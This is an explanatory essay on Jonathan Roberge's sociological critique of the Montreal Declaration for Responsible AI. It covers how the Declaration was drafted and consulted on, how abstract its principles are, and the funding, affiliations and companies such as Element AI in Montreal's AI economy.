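# Jonathan Roberge's critique of AI ethics and the Montreal Declaration

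## What is the Montreal Declaration, and how does Jonathan Roberge study it?

The Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence is a voluntary set of ten ethical principles for people and organisations that develop, sell or use AI. A team based at the Université de Montréal drafted it between November 2017 and December 2018. At the time, politicians, scientists and newspapers were presenting Montreal as a world centre for deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Jonathan Roberge, a sociologist who works in Montreal, has studied the Declaration with several co-authors. They focus less on its moral philosophy than on what it did for the local AI economy.

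### The text and its backers

The Declaration began at a forum that the Université de Montréal organised on the socially responsible development of AI. In *The Montréal Declaration*, Bengio (2018), a computer scientist who took part in the project from early on, places the first draft at this forum, on 2 November 2017. The Declaration's website gives the following day, 3 November, as the start of "co-construction", the team's name for drafting principles through workshops with citizens, experts and interested parties. The first draft had seven values: autonomy, justice, well-being, privacy, democracy, knowledge and responsibility. The version signed on 4 December 2018, before about 500 people at the Society for Arts and Technology in Montreal, had ten principles.

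Two professors at the university directed the co-construction. Marc-Antoine Dilhac is a philosopher who held a Canada Research Chair in public ethics and political theory, and Christophe Abrassart teaches in the School of Design. Their *Démarche et méthodologie* (Dilhac and Abrassart, 2018), the opening part of the official report, describes the method. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and the head of the Montreal research institute Mila, sat on the steering committee. Dilhac later told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, that the working group drew on philosophy, ethics, the social sciences, law, medicine and computer science. It had support from the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's public research funder, and from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which had paid for deep learning research when few others would.

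The Declaration has three stated aims:

- to develop an ethical framework for the development and deployment of AI;
- to guide the digital transition so that everyone benefits from it;
- to open a national and international forum on equitable, inclusive and ecologically sustainable AI.

The Declaration's ten principles are well-being, respect for autonomy, protection of privacy and intimacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity and inclusion, prudence, responsibility, and sustainable development. Dilhac counts 60 subprinciples and 35 public policy recommendations under them. The principles are not ranked. Dilhac gives the example of medical data, where privacy may matter less than elsewhere, provided using the data improves patients' health and each patient consents.

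Signing the Declaration is voluntary and creates no legal duty. Dilhac told the committee that it is not binding and compared it with the Helsinki Declaration, the medical profession's statement of research ethics. But Bengio wrote that the principles should form the basis of new rules and laws, and Dilhac wanted them to guide industrial standards and legislation. Dilhac also complained to the committee that companies were too eager to write the ethical principles and the laws themselves. The drafters did not offer the Declaration as a replacement for law, so the dispute over the critique is mostly about what the Declaration did in practice.

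The Montréal Declaration's page *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration* listed 306 signatories on 1 May 2026, up from 277 in September 2024. Individual citizens sign separately. The signatories include the City of Montreal, Mila, McGill University, the Université de Montréal's hospital centre, many private companies, several professional orders and the Quebec Liberal Party, which governed the province for most of the drafting period. The Munich "embassy" of the Republic of Užupis, a playful micronation in an artists' quarter of Vilnius, has also signed. The total is a poor measure of commitment because it counts all these signatories equally, and the 2024 list seems to have counted one company twice, as "Prologue.AI" and "Prologue AI".

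### Roberge and the texts that carry the critique

Roberge is a full professor at the Institut national de la recherche scientifique (INRS), a research university with a centre for urban and cultural studies in Montreal. He founded the Nenic Lab there as part of the Canada Research Chair in Digital Culture. Loughborough University's profile *Professor Jonathan Roberge* dates the chair to 2012. With Robert Seyfert, he edited *Algorithmic Cultures* (2016), a collection on how algorithms and culture shape one another.

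From 2021 to 2024, Roberge led the Canadian team of Shaping AI, a project on public controversies over AI in Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada and France. According to INRS, the partners shared a budget of more than 2.4 million Canadian dollars. The Canadian team's work includes *Sciences et dissonances*, a report by Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and colleagues on how Canadian AI researchers see their field. The team found a wide gap between the promotional story that Canadian public institutions and media tell about AI and the researchers' own situation.

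Roberge's current post is closer to cultural policy. Madoyan (2024) reports in *Jonathan Roberge to Head Research Chair in French-language AI and Digital Technologies* that he co-directs a new Quebec research chair with Destiny Tchehouali of the Université du Québec à Montréal, with 1.88 million dollars in funding over five years. The Fonds de recherche du Québec, which also supported the Declaration, awarded the chair through a competition. Roberge thus criticises Quebec's public research system from inside it, as most academics in the province would have to.

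Roberge, Marius Senneville and Kevin Morin make their critique of the Declaration and the milieu that produced it in three texts they wrote together.

- Roberge, Senneville and Morin (2020), in *How to translate artificial intelligence?*, an article in the journal *Big Data & Society*, compare the Declaration with Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 hearing before the US Congress and with the debate on "killer robots".
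- Roberge, Morin and Senneville (2020), in *Deep Learning's Governmentality*, treat the Declaration as one part of Montreal's AI economy. The INRS repository gives 2020 as the year of this book chapter, while the record of the open-access copy has 2019.
- A 2022 article in the French journal *Réseaux*, for which Guillaume Dandurand joined the other three, deals with governance and the rise and fall of Element AI, a Montreal start-up that Bengio co-founded. EspaceINRS, the institute's repository, lists it under a title that asks whether narwhals and unicorns hide themselves away to die.

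*Reconfiguration des liens de collaboration entre acteurs industriels et universitaires* (Senneville-Robert, 2021), a master's thesis that Roberge supervised, examines how collaboration between companies and universities in AI research has changed in Montreal and Toronto.

Roberge and his co-authors argue that the Declaration let its backers set the terms of the debate on AI ethics without committing themselves to anything of substance. They also argue that it lent legitimacy to Montreal's AI companies and laboratories, and helped a voluntary text take the place of binding regulation.

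In the chapter, Roberge and colleagues study the Declaration, an ethics charter, as part of their sociology of deep learning. Much writing about algorithms pictures them as black boxes, devices whose inner workings nobody outside can see. The media scholar Taina Bucher advised researchers not to fear the black box, not to expect the solution inside it, and to consider "the boxing of the box". Roberge and colleagues follow the last piece of advice by examining the money, institutions, press coverage and official language around the technology. They call the political economy of AI one of the biggest and most opaque boxes of all. They therefore treat the Declaration as the same kind of evidence as a grant, a new building or a newspaper profile.

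Their fieldwork in Montreal, from 2016 to 2018, included interviews with 12 machine learning specialists and 4 science journalists. They also collected more than 400 articles from local newspapers and monthlies in French and English. This material is well suited to studying how scientists and the press talked about AI while the Declaration was being developed. It is less useful for studying how the Declaration was later used, because the fieldwork ended the year it was launched. The interview counts also don't list workshop participants as a separate group.

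### Translation

The first of the three concepts behind the critique is translation, which comes from the French sociologist Michel Callon. It is the process by which some actors restate a problem in their own words, persuade others to accept that version, and come to speak for them. Callon's best-known case, from 1986, concerns marine biologists who wanted to cultivate scallops in the Bay of Saint-Brieuc, where stocks were falling. The biologists restated the fishermen's problem as a research question about whether scallop larvae would attach themselves to collectors in the water. They persuaded the fishermen's representatives that everyone had an interest in the answer, and afterwards they spoke for both the fishermen and the scallops. Translation doesn't require anyone to lie, but whoever words the problem makes some answers easier to give than others.

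The Declaration can be read in the same way. People had both hopes and fears about AI, and Bengio's worries included autonomous weapons, lost jobs and discrimination. The drafters restated these as a question about how to develop AI responsibly. Dilhac and Abrassart record that members of the public and interested parties asked whether writing ethical principles for AI didn't amount to endorsing it, and why the team did not criticize it instead. They took the objection seriously, but answered that criticism would neither stop nor redirect innovation, and urged the objectors to join the deliberation. Whether to build the technology was then no longer the question. More than 500 people took part in the workshops, and Dilhac could later present the principles to Parliament as the product of a consultation with citizens.

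The last step in a translation is the appearance of a spokesperson. Bengio wrote in 2018 that society had given him a voice, because governments and the media wanted to hear from a pioneer of the science. Roberge returned to the subject with two doctoral students in a case study of Bengio as a *porte-parole*, or spokesperson (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Roberge, 2024). They chose him for his central place in the Canadian AI ecosystem (the network of universities, institutes, companies, investors and public funders), his closeness to politicians and his presence in the media.

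Campaigns for clean water or seat belts also had to restate a problem, find allies and speak on their behalf, so describing this process as translation is not in itself an accusation. The 2020 article is critical because it also claims that the stakeholders did this while "avoiding substantive commitment", and that claim needs separate evidence.

### Governmentality and cybernetic governance

Governmentality is Michel Foucault's term for the techniques and kinds of knowledge by which people govern themselves and others. Roberge and colleagues draw three ideas from it in the chapter: power and knowledge are inseparable, they move through networks rather than sitting in one place, and authority works through practical techniques such as forms, statistics or guidelines. For example, a dashboard display that leads drivers to watch their own speed is closer to what Foucault had in mind than the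 more familiar power of a police officer who fines a speeding driver.

Under the Declaration's principle of prudence, for example, everyone involved in AI development should anticipate harmful consequences and take measures against them. Developers are meant to examine their own conduct, without an inspector, using a vocabulary that university experts helped supply. Roberge and colleagues still consider this an exercise of power, even though nobody gives an order. They reject the idea that the Declaration is an ideology hiding the truth, and they see the critic's job as finding out how it was built, not to destroy it.

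Roberge and colleagues call the kind of state that goes with this "cybernetic governance". Cybernetics is the study of control through feedback, as when a thermostat measures a room's temperature and adjusts the heating. A government on this model steers by circulating money, information and feedback among "partners". It uses its power to enable things to move, and it seldom forbids or limits what the partners do. Roberge and colleagues observe that in Montreal the word "governance" nearly always meant good governance, and that it drew nearly everyone into a game of collective self-management.

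The relationship between the Declaration and its public sponsors illustrates the idea. A provincial funder supported the drafting. Just before the launch, an International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technologies was announced, and Quebec's chief scientist said that the Declaration's principles would most certainly serve as its basis. Public support thus helped produce the principles, which then helped justify another public body. Roberge and colleagues see this exchange as typical, because the legitimacy of each side reflects on the other.

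They object that such circulation leaves no room for an independent regulator. In an older conception of the state, regulators stay at arm's length from those they regulate. The chapter even claims that the Declaration and the Observatory "obliterate" any notion of checks and balances. The list of signatories lends this some support, because Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, and its financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers, both signed the same text as the private companies. But "obliterate" is too strong, since both regulators keep their statutory powers whatever they sign.

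## What does Roberge object to in the Declaration's text and consultation?

Roberge and his co-authors make their broadest charge in the abstract of their 2020 article, where they call the Declaration a prime example of how stakeholders "establish the terms of the debate" on ethical AI "while avoiding substantive commitment". The article's two companion cases are "killer robots" and Zuckerberg's hearing, which concerns his claim that machine learning would solve his platform's problems.

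The book chapter objects specifically that the Declaration's principles are abstract and in places naive, that "co-construction" is an elastic word, and that the observatory created alongside the Declaration had too few social scientists. Whether the backers set the terms depends on who wrote the draft and how much the public could change, and whether they avoided commitment depends on what the clauses oblige anyone to do.

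### Who set the terms

Nine people wrote the first draft. The full French report, Déclaration de Montréal (2018), lists philosophers, computer scientists, a law professor and a public health professor among them. Five held posts at the Université de Montréal, including Bengio and Dilhac. Another member, Joëlle Pineau of McGill, directed a Facebook AI laboratory. This group chose the seven values before any workshop met. Dilhac and Abrassart acknowledge that the organisers first settled which principles belonged in a declaration on AI ethics, then asked citizens how controversies might arise and how to respond to them. The 2020 article seems right on this point.

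Participants could shape the Declaration to some extent. The academic team kept the draft simple and consensual so that the public could interpret and complete it, and participants could propose a new principle where an issue fitted none of the seven. Participants at one table discussing self-driving cars added security. Those who discussed the courts wanted a large public consultation on the theme "for or against AI in justice" before anyone used AI there, which reopened the question of whether to use the technology at all. But the academic team explains in its report that it arrived at the final principles through its own deliberation, and that the Declaration is not a plain record of what people said in the workshops.

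### How abstract the principles are

In the chapter, Roberge and colleagues describe the ten principles as each more general and abstract than the last. They call some "overly naive" and say others contradict the economics of deep learning. In the reading guide to the Montréal Declaration (2018), the drafters also write that the principles "remain general and abstract".

Dilhac and Abrassart also see a use for abstraction. They offer the principles as a moral vocabulary and try it out on a medical chatbot called Melody. If Melody gets a diagnosis wrong, the problem is responsibility. If the patient can't judge the advice, the problem is autonomy. Choosing between paying for chatbots and training more doctors is a question of equity. This vocabulary helps people notice problems and argue about them, but they must still work out what to do when two values conflict.

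The chapter's only example is Principle 6.2, which says that the development of AI systems "must help eliminate relationships of domination" that arise from differences in power, wealth or knowledge between people or groups. Suppose that a bank signs the Declaration and then buys a credit-scoring system, which tells it a great deal about borrowers who know almost nothing about the system. It is unclear whether the bank is in breach. The clause applies to "AIS development", so the duty might fall on the bank, the supplier or the researchers who published the method. The drafters don't define domination, although their glossary explains "filter bubble" and "rebound effect". They also don't specify how much help is enough, so the bank could cite a free course in financial literacy as its help.

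The Declaration also has no committee, auditor or court to decide complaints, and no penalty for violations. Even if a critic convinced everybody that the bank had broken 6.2, the bank would get some bad publicity but remain a signatory.

The economic complaint is that large companies owe much of their lead in deep learning to data and computing power that others lack. Read strictly, Principle 6.2 would put a good part of the industry in breach on the day it signed. That alone doesn't make the clause naive, because ideals usually conflict with present facts, as a ban on hiring discrimination does when employers discriminate. The drafters also suggested parts of a way to get from the present economy to the one they wanted. Principle 6.7 supports shared algorithms and open training data, and 7.6 calls for enough variety in AI services to prevent de facto monopolies. But preventing monopolies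 is work for a competition authority, and a dominant company has little reason to do it to itself. Principle 6.2 makes sense as a political aim but has very little content as an undertaking by a private company.

Other clauses are far more definite. Under Principle 9.3, "the decision to kill must always be made by human beings", and nobody may transfer responsibility for it to an AI system. An army that fielded a weapon which chose and attacked people without a human decision would be in breach. People could still argue about borderline cases, such as whether an officer who releases a weapon over an area in the morning has "decided" to kill the person it finds in the afternoon, but they would be arguing about a known event and known people. Gibert (2018), in *Rapport de la coconstruction en ligne et des mémoires reçus*, found that a very strong majority of respondents to the team's online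 questionnaire rejected autonomous weapons that kill human beings, and several wanted a legal ban.

Several demands on companies are just as concrete:

- Principle 5.3 gives the relevant public authorities and stakeholders access to the code of all algorithms, private ones included, for verification.
- Principle 5.9 requires that users can easily tell whether they are dealing with a chatbot or a person.
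- Principle 8.3 requires strict tests of reliability and security before a system reaches the market, even if it is free, and opens those tests to the authorities.

Many software companies would find 5.3 expensive to honour. The charge of vagueness therefore doesn't apply to all of the Declaration's 62 numbered clauses, and Roberge and colleagues chose one of the softest. But nobody rules on a breach of any clause, including 9.3 and 5.3, and a breach has no consequences. Precise wording still has some value, because it lets a journalist or an employee show that a signatory has broken its word. That is a modest commitment, and probably less than the 2020 article means by a substantive one.

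Roberge and colleagues could have made a stronger case from clauses they don't discuss. Under Principle 9.5, it is "not reasonable to place blame" on the people who developed or used a reliable system if it causes harm while being used as intended. The French glossary defines reliability as a probability of success between 51 and 100 per cent. Taken literally, the two passages would excuse the makers of a system that fails 49 times in 100. The drafters almost certainly didn't mean this, but it is hard to imagine them keeping such a definition in a text that a court would apply.

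The English and French versions also commit signatories to different things. In the English text of 9.2, a human being "must" take the final decision on matters that affect a person's life or reputation, "where time and circumstance permit". The French text in the 2018 report has no such exception, but it uses the weaker "devrait" (should).

### What co-construction consisted of

Roberge and colleagues write that the Declaration and the observatory were both presented as the "co-construction" of knowledge with the public, and that in practice the term is a "malleable, if not shallow, signifier". By this they mean a word that people can use to mean whatever suits them. They don't examine a workshop or quote a participant to support the charge, although the Declaration team's own records are detailed enough to test it.

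Dilhac and Abrassart tied the word to four conditions: diverse groups, good information beforehand, moderation, and many small meetings instead of one large one. The workshops ran from February to October 2018. Most were three-hour "citizen cafés" in public libraries. At full-day sessions in Montreal and Quebec City, members of the public sat with experts, unions, companies and professional bodies. In *Rapport des résultats des ateliers de coconstruction de l'hiver*, Voarino, Vézy and colleagues (2018) analysed the winter round, in which several hundred people worked at 45 tables.

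| Sector | Tables, winter 2018 |
|---|---|
| Health | 12 |
| Smart cities and connected objects | 11 |
| Education | 9 |
| Courts and predictive policing | 8 |
| Work | 5 |

On 9 October the team held a workshop at the Canadian Cultural Centre in Paris. The team's list of topics for the whole year also includes the environment, and democracy and media propaganda. People who did not attend could send a written submission or fill in the online questionnaire, which had 35 questions, five for each of the seven draft values. Only 83 people answered it, 17 of them in English, and Gibert notes that several already knew a lot about AI.

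It would be unfair to call the consultation's evening at a Montreal library shallow. Eight people at one table received a short story set in 2025. In it, self-driving cars travel at 50 km/h in protected lanes and must slow to 25 km/h elsewhere. Campaigners for walking and cycling disrupt the lanes, knowing that the cars' algorithms will protect anyone outside the vehicle. The participants wrote their worries on sticky notes, discussed them for about 45 minutes and voted with coloured dots. They settled on the hacking of a centralised system, settings that might vary with social class, and the loss of spontaneity and freedom of movement. Then they proposed measures for 2018 to 2020, including a committee of several parties with real power to decide, and wrote an imaginary newspaper front page for March 2020.

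The criticism fits the recruitment a little better. The organisers found participants through universities, research centres, partners' websites and the libraries. Men and women came in nearly equal numbers, but a large majority of participants had post-secondary education and were between 19 and 34, which is a weakness by the team's own standard of diversity. A separate session at the Maison d'Haïti, with secondary school students and pensioners from the Saint-Michel district, suggests what the other tables may have missed. Discussing a smart refrigerator, participants talked about cooking as a human relationship and about its "touch of love". Nobody had raised these points in the other consultations that used the same scenario.

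The participants' proposals pose a bigger problem for the Declaration than the chapter's remark about signifiers. The winter tables produced 190 priority proposals. Participants at every table, whatever its sector, wanted legal provisions, training for everyone, and independent bodies to oversee AI. Legal provisions were the largest category in education, health and the courts. People asked for a right to have a human judge hear any appeal against a computer's decision, a state corporation for AI, and a tax on data to pay for independent impact studies. Participants at one table wanted to nationalise AI and make programmers civil servants. One participant explained that the aim was less to know whom to sue when things go wrong than to have binding ways to prevent it.

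Voarino and colleagues, from the Declaration's own team, conclude that participants clearly leaned towards governance by the state. Incentives for companies, and insurance or contractual schemes, were the least popular solutions. Participants also supported ethical codes, but as one instrument among many. This is the best evidence for Roberge's critique, because citizens asked above all for law and the Declaration that companies and individuals now sign is voluntary.

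The consultation did change that text. Labroots (2017) reproduces parts of the first draft, in which the development of AI "should ultimately promote the well-being of all sentient creatures". In the 2018 version, AI "must permit the growth" of that well-being, and five clauses explain what this involves. The draft principle on autonomy also included responsible control of the autonomy of computer systems. The final principle drops this, focuses on people's control over their own lives, and adds clauses against propaganda and techniques that capture attention.

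Issues raised at the consultation tables led the team to split justice into equity and diversity, and to add principles of prudence and environmental sustainability. The team dropped knowledge as a separate principle and put demands for explanations of algorithmic decisions under democratic participation. Most participants also insisted that a human being should make the final decision, which is now the substance of Principle 9.2. Tracing every clause back to a table would be hard, and the team doesn't claim that it's possible. The participants still visibly influenced the principles, which aren't binding.

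### The observatory's members

Roberge and colleagues briefly complain that the observatory had more members from computer science than from sociology and communication studies combined. They take this as a sign of a poor understanding of what social science can contribute. If the comparison is accurate, the criticism has some merit, because the observatory's subject is societal impacts. But they do not give a count or a list of members, and the comparison leaves out law, philosophy, economics and political science, which also study the effects of technology on society. They also made this criticism when the observatory was, by their own description, nascent.

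The Declaration's credits list 18 people, of whom four were professors of computer science and five worked in philosophy or ethics, so computer scientists didn't dominate. However, none of the 18 had a post in a sociology or communication department, so the fields that Roberge and colleagues found missing from the observatory were also missing from the drafting team. Robohub's *The Montreal Declaration*, which defends the project, does mention sociologists among those who took part in the wider process.

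### Whether the recommendations meet the objection

The drafters reply most directly to the charge of abstraction with 35 policy recommendations, which Dilhac described to Parliament. These cover algorithmic governance, digital literacy, the inclusion of diversity, and ecological sustainability. In *Les chantiers prioritaires et leurs recommandations pour le développement responsable de l'IA*, Voarino, Gagné and colleagues (2018) present them as tools for public authorities, companies and citizens, selected from the workshop results. Dilhac and Abrassart add that the recommendations are meant mainly for Quebec and Canada. Some would require changing the law, while others would have professional bodies revise their codes of conduct or companies adopt a new ethical framework.

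The Declaration's team knew that ethical codes are weak. Voarino and colleagues observe that the codes of the engineers' association IEEE, the Asilomar conference, Google, Microsoft and IBM rest essentially on self-regulation. Roberge and colleagues say the same of the Declaration. Dilhac and Abrassart worried that people forget reports of this kind as soon as they come out. They wanted the debate to move to where politicians and regulators make decisions, and they wanted a permanent institution to continue the work. They also presented the Declaration as open to revision as the technology and people's experience of it developed.

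The recommendations answer much of the complaint about abstraction, since they turn values into measures and direct them at particular institutions. They do much less about commitment, because whoever makes a recommendation asks somebody else to act and takes on no duty. A company could sign the ten principles and leave the recommendations that need new laws to the Quebec and federal governments.

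## Whose interests does the ethics discourse serve, on his team's evidence?

Signing the Declaration required very little of a company, but Roberge and his co-authors think the people and institutions behind it gained a lot. They look for these gains in Montreal's AI economy by examining who received public money, who sat on which board and who paid the scientists.

### Money, posts and data

Roberge and his colleagues interviewed 16 specialists and journalists for their chapter. Most largely shared the consensus view of AI in Montreal, and only two or three were critical. The chapter quotes two interviewees, both from that minority.

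The findings about money and appointments depend less on the interviews, because they come mostly from official announcements and the press. Quebec's economy minister, Dominique Anglade, said her government would not "sprinkle" its investments. The government put C$100 million into an AI cluster, a body meant to develop the local industry, and 80 per cent of that money went to Mila. The two men who presided over the cluster were Guy Breton, head of the Université de Montréal, which leads Mila, and the businessman Pierre Boivin. Some months later, Boivin also became chair of Mila's board.

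Roberge and colleagues point out that Quebec is a small society with concentrated elites, and complain that the rush to be efficient left no time to ask why the same people kept turning up. The chapter and Senneville-Robert's thesis give several examples, but Roberge and colleagues don't accuse anyone of breaking a rule.

| Person | Roles in the years around the Declaration |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Head of Mila; co-founder of Element AI; co-drafter of the Declaration |
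| Guy Breton | Head of the Université de Montréal; co-leader of the AI cluster |
| Pierre Boivin | Co-leader of the AI cluster; later chair of Mila's board |
| Joëlle Pineau | Professor at McGill; director of Facebook's Montreal AI laboratory; co-drafter of the Declaration |
| Lyse Langlois | Professor at Université Laval; member of the Declaration's committee; director of the observatory |

Quebec would probably have sent most of its AI money to its one world-famous deep learning laboratory anyway, and a shortage of experts explains some of the overlap. But the arrangement left researchers outside the circle with little influence. A computer scientist who works in healthcare compared the policy to betting everything on one number at roulette, and feared that other kinds of AI research would lack funding. At least two others at public universities told the team that they had almost no graduate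 students left.

Many leading scientists also had a dual affiliation, holding a university post and a company post at once. Hugo Larochelle, for example, worked for the Université de Montréal and Google Brain, and Doina Precup for McGill and DeepMind. Professors who went into industry used to give up teaching and basic research. Dual affiliation let them continue both while gaining access to computing power and data that university laboratories lack. It also brought companies close to new ideas and to students. Roberge and colleagues object that the people involved presented dual affiliation as a necessity, when it was a series of choices that the public could have debated.

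Their account of "open science" is similar. AI researchers publish their methods freely and regard sharing as progress in itself. This suits the companies, because a scientist can join a corporate laboratory and still publish, and the company can follow university research as it appears. But a scientist whom the team met in the summer of 2017 called this openness "just fake", because companies share the algorithm and keep the data. A laboratory without the right data can't do much with the algorithm alone. The scientist was exaggerating a little, since public datasets exist, but these rarely match the data that commercial products need. The healthcare researcher described start-ups offering their services in exchange for access to any sizeable database.

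The team sees a premise behind all this that hardly anyone in Montreal questioned. In a conference paper within Kotliar, Ribak and colleagues' *Algorithmic Production Beyond Silicon Valley* (2020), Roberge and Senneville describe it as the assumption that AI is a force for the "betterment of humankind". The interviews that showed consensus fit this description, but using them this way is risky. If agreement is a sign of shared interests and dissent is a sign of what is really going on, no interview could have counted against the argument.

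### Where ethics comes in

Roberge and colleagues count four pillars in the Quebec government's AI strategy: the cluster, the Declaration, the observatory and the Cité de l'IA, an AI district in the old industrial neighbourhood of Mile-Ex. Mila moved there in January 2019. Its neighbours included Element AI, Microsoft's Maluuba, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI laboratory and a research division of Thales, a French military contractor. Roberge and colleagues think the district may be the most important of the four because of the jobs, investment and floor space it accounts for. In their account, ethics is a small part of the strategy, but it makes the other parts look more respectable, and official backing makes the ethics look more respectable too.

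The Declaration is an odd pillar for a government strategy, since a university team wrote it. Senneville-Robert gives better evidence of the connection than the chapter does. In May 2018, months before the Declaration was final, official advisers recommended a centre of expertise in responsible AI in a strategy report for Quebec's economy ministry. They expected the centre to help make the region more competitive. They also recommended the observatory, which later received more than C$2 million a year for at least five years. So the advisers did treat ethics as an economic asset.

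Senneville-Robert also gives figures that weaken the chapter's complaint about the observatory's membership. The observatory initially brought together more than 80 researchers from the social sciences, 54 from science and technology and 21 from health. The chapter's narrower comparison could still be correct, because "social sciences" covers more than sociology and communication studies, but the figures don't suggest that social scientists as a whole were underrepresented.

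Roberge and colleagues don't describe any of this as a conspiracy, or as an ideology hiding "any sort of naked truth". They credit Bengio with "genuine efforts" to promote an ethical and socially minded AI, but object that he celebrated Element AI's commercial success at the same time and sometimes mixed up his public and private affiliations in talks. He criticised the concentration of talent and computing power in a few large companies, yet seldom turned down a chance to work with them. The argument doesn't depend on his motives, because a sincere person in his position would still have benefited from Montreal's reputation for ethics.

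His position was unusual. An unpublished survey of the Quebec press, which the chapter cites, found his name in 126 of the 161 articles on AI developments that *La Presse* ran between May 2016 and July 2017. In *If (world2vec) Then vec2politics*, Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Roberge (2024) argue more broadly from their case study of him that the community that builds AI now also produces the theories of how politics and society should adapt to it.

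### Element AI

Ethics and commercial interest coincided most visibly at Element AI. Mila announced the launch of this "start-up factory" on its website, adding that it would work with the data science institute IVADO to encourage spin-off companies from Montreal's AI research. The company later sold AI systems to businesses in fields such as insurance, banking and logistics. More than 20 professors from across Canada did research for it or advised it. When Mila moved in nearby, Element AI posted a picture of Bengio with the greeting "see you in the stairwell".

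The company raised C$137.5 million in 2017 and C$200 million in 2019, part of it public money. The Business Development Bank of Canada joined the first round, and the Caisse de dépôt et placement du Québec, which invests the province's public pension funds, joined the second.

Senneville-Robert explains why a company like Element AI would want to talk about ethics. Its customers were businesses that dealt with the public. Many people were afraid of AI, which made these businesses hesitate to buy, so Element AI had to reassure the public. Its chief executive, Jean-François Gagné, complained that the designers and users of AI faced no particular constraints. He warned that people would eventually rebel, with devastating effects on the technology's development.

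The company set up a government relations team, opened a London office for its "AI for Good" programme and took part in panels on privacy and bias. An employee told Senneville-Robert that federal officials had asked it for advice on the AI platform for Canada's G7 presidency. It also promoted data trusts, legal arrangements in which trustees look after data on other people's behalf. These would protect citizens while giving Canadian companies access to data from public spaces. Senneville-Robert assumes that the company's worries about AI were sincere, but finds that they undeniably coincided with its commercial interest.

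This is persuasive about Element AI, which wanted some regulation rather than none, as long as it calmed the public without slowing the industry's growth. But Senneville-Robert doesn't show that the Declaration itself won the company a client, an investor or a favourable rule.

Element AI's good reputation did not save the business either. Its first attempts at products ran into trouble after the 2017 funding round, and its 2019 investors demanded performance targets, which usually meant patents. That October, the company told Canada's national robotics research network that it was leaving, which The Logic's *Element AI drops out of robotics research-funding group to focus on commercialization* presented as a sign of its renewed focus on selling software. Its staff fell from more than 500 to about 350 by early 2020. ServiceNow, an American business software company, bought it at the end of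 that year.

Senneville-Robert concluded that the company was too essential for governments to let it fail, and one of his interviewees described it as almost "too-big-to-fail". The sale had made that conclusion out of date before the thesis came out in January 2021.

The narwhals and unicorns in the title of the 2022 *Réseaux* article are start-ups worth more than a billion dollars; "narwhal" is the Canadian nickname. The subtitle, as EspaceINRS gives it, mentions cybernetics, governance and Element AI. Roberge and his co-authors treat the company's history as an episode in cybernetic governance. If they are right, the company's failure reflects badly on the institutions that promoted it as well as on its managers.

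### The comparison with Toronto

Senneville-Robert's thesis compares the AI ecosystems of Montreal and Toronto, using 12 interviews across the two cities and a systematic review of Quebec and Ontario newspapers. At least one of the interviews took place after Element AI's 2019 funding round, so they are not exactly the same 12 interviews used in the chapter.

He describes the Declaration as a device for capturing the legitimacy that normally belongs to citizens. Senneville-Robert calls it a "weapon of mass legitimation". Scientists such as Bengio first lend the project their technical credibility. About 500 people attend workshops, and the organisers treat them as spokespeople for the population. Their participation gives the final text a democratic character. The scientists can then speak with authority on social questions outside their field, and negotiate from a stronger position over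 new arrangements between universities and companies.

Roberge's main source is an AI professor who attended one of the workshops and has no tie to Mila or the corporate laboratories. The professor found the scenarios too close to science fiction and would have preferred to discuss the companies already selling people's data. The professor also said that asking citizens whether robots should kill people could produce only one answer. The professor thought the Declaration began with good intentions and became a "media object" that the Université de Montréal used to fill the vacant niche of ethical AI.

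One person's impression of one workshop is weak evidence for a claim about all of them. Senneville-Robert also says the consultation lasted a little over three months, but the Declaration team's own records run from February to October 2018. He argues that participants had little chance to depart from the organisers' positions, yet groups at the winter workshops asked for binding law and independent oversight, and one wanted to nationalise AI. If the drafters captured the citizens' legitimacy, they did so later, when they cited the workshops in support of a voluntary text.

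The professor also knew of companies that had refused to sign because their lawyers found nothing in the text that a company could properly commit to. This is hearsay, but it suggests that some companies took signing more seriously than the critique implies. It also supports the complaint that the principles are too abstract.

Toronto is a useful test of how much legitimacy a consultation can produce. In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed to redevelop Quayside, on the city's waterfront, with a great deal of digital technology. It promised a year-long, US$50 million public consultation and later reported consulting more than 21,000 residents, about forty times as many people as attended the Montreal workshops. A large opposition campaign still formed. Some opponents objected to data handling and privacy risks, others to the transfer of public functions to a private company.

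Consulting people therefore doesn't automatically win their support. Montreal and Toronto may have differed because professors ran the Montreal exercise and it produced a text, while in Toronto a company wanted to build on a particular piece of land. Senneville-Robert attributes Montreal's stronger attachment to ethics to how its research is organised. Mila and Bengio were at the centre, so Bengio's commitment to ethics spread through the local university community, whereas Toronto's ecosystem was more fragmented.

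### Martin's more radical argument

Éric Martin, who teaches at a college in Saint-Jean-sur-Richelieu, near Montreal, uses the word "ideology" without such reservations. Martin (2021) argues in *L'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle, ou la misère de la philosophie 2.0* that AI ethics is a discourse of legitimation that manufactures "social acceptability" for a new stage of capitalism. He builds on the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis and the Quebec sociologist Michel Freitag. In his view, ethicists arrive after others have decided to develop the technology, so they ask how to program a self-driving car but never whether to build one. He argues that their principles then reassure the public and disarm opponents. He compares this to Slavoj Žižek's account of fair-trade coffee, in which the customer buys relief from guilt along with the product.

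On the Declaration, Martin points to Dilhac's closeness to Bengio, the industry's leading scientist. The Université de Montréal reported that the two worked "hand in hand" on the principles of ethical AI. Dilhac later became an associate member of Mila and sat with Bengio on the federal government's advisory council on AI.

Martin's evidence about investment is more direct than anything in the chapter. Montréal International, the agency that recruits foreign companies to the city, used the Declaration as a selling point. In October 2018, the founder of Good AI Capital, a Silicon Valley fund that was opening in Montreal, said the city's interest in ethics would attract more talent than competing on salaries, where it couldn't win. He was talking about the city's general reputation, before the Declaration was final, but he was an investor giving the kind of reason the critics suspect.

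Roberge and colleagues share Martin's suspicion that ethics helps the industry, but they only trace how the network behind it formed. Martin thinks only a different kind of society could bring the technology under control. He also repeats the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's complaint that sociologists who study alliances around a technology tend to focus on a few official actors and overlook class and resistance. That complaint would apply well to Roberge's study of 12 specialists and 4 journalists, though Martin doesn't direct it at him.

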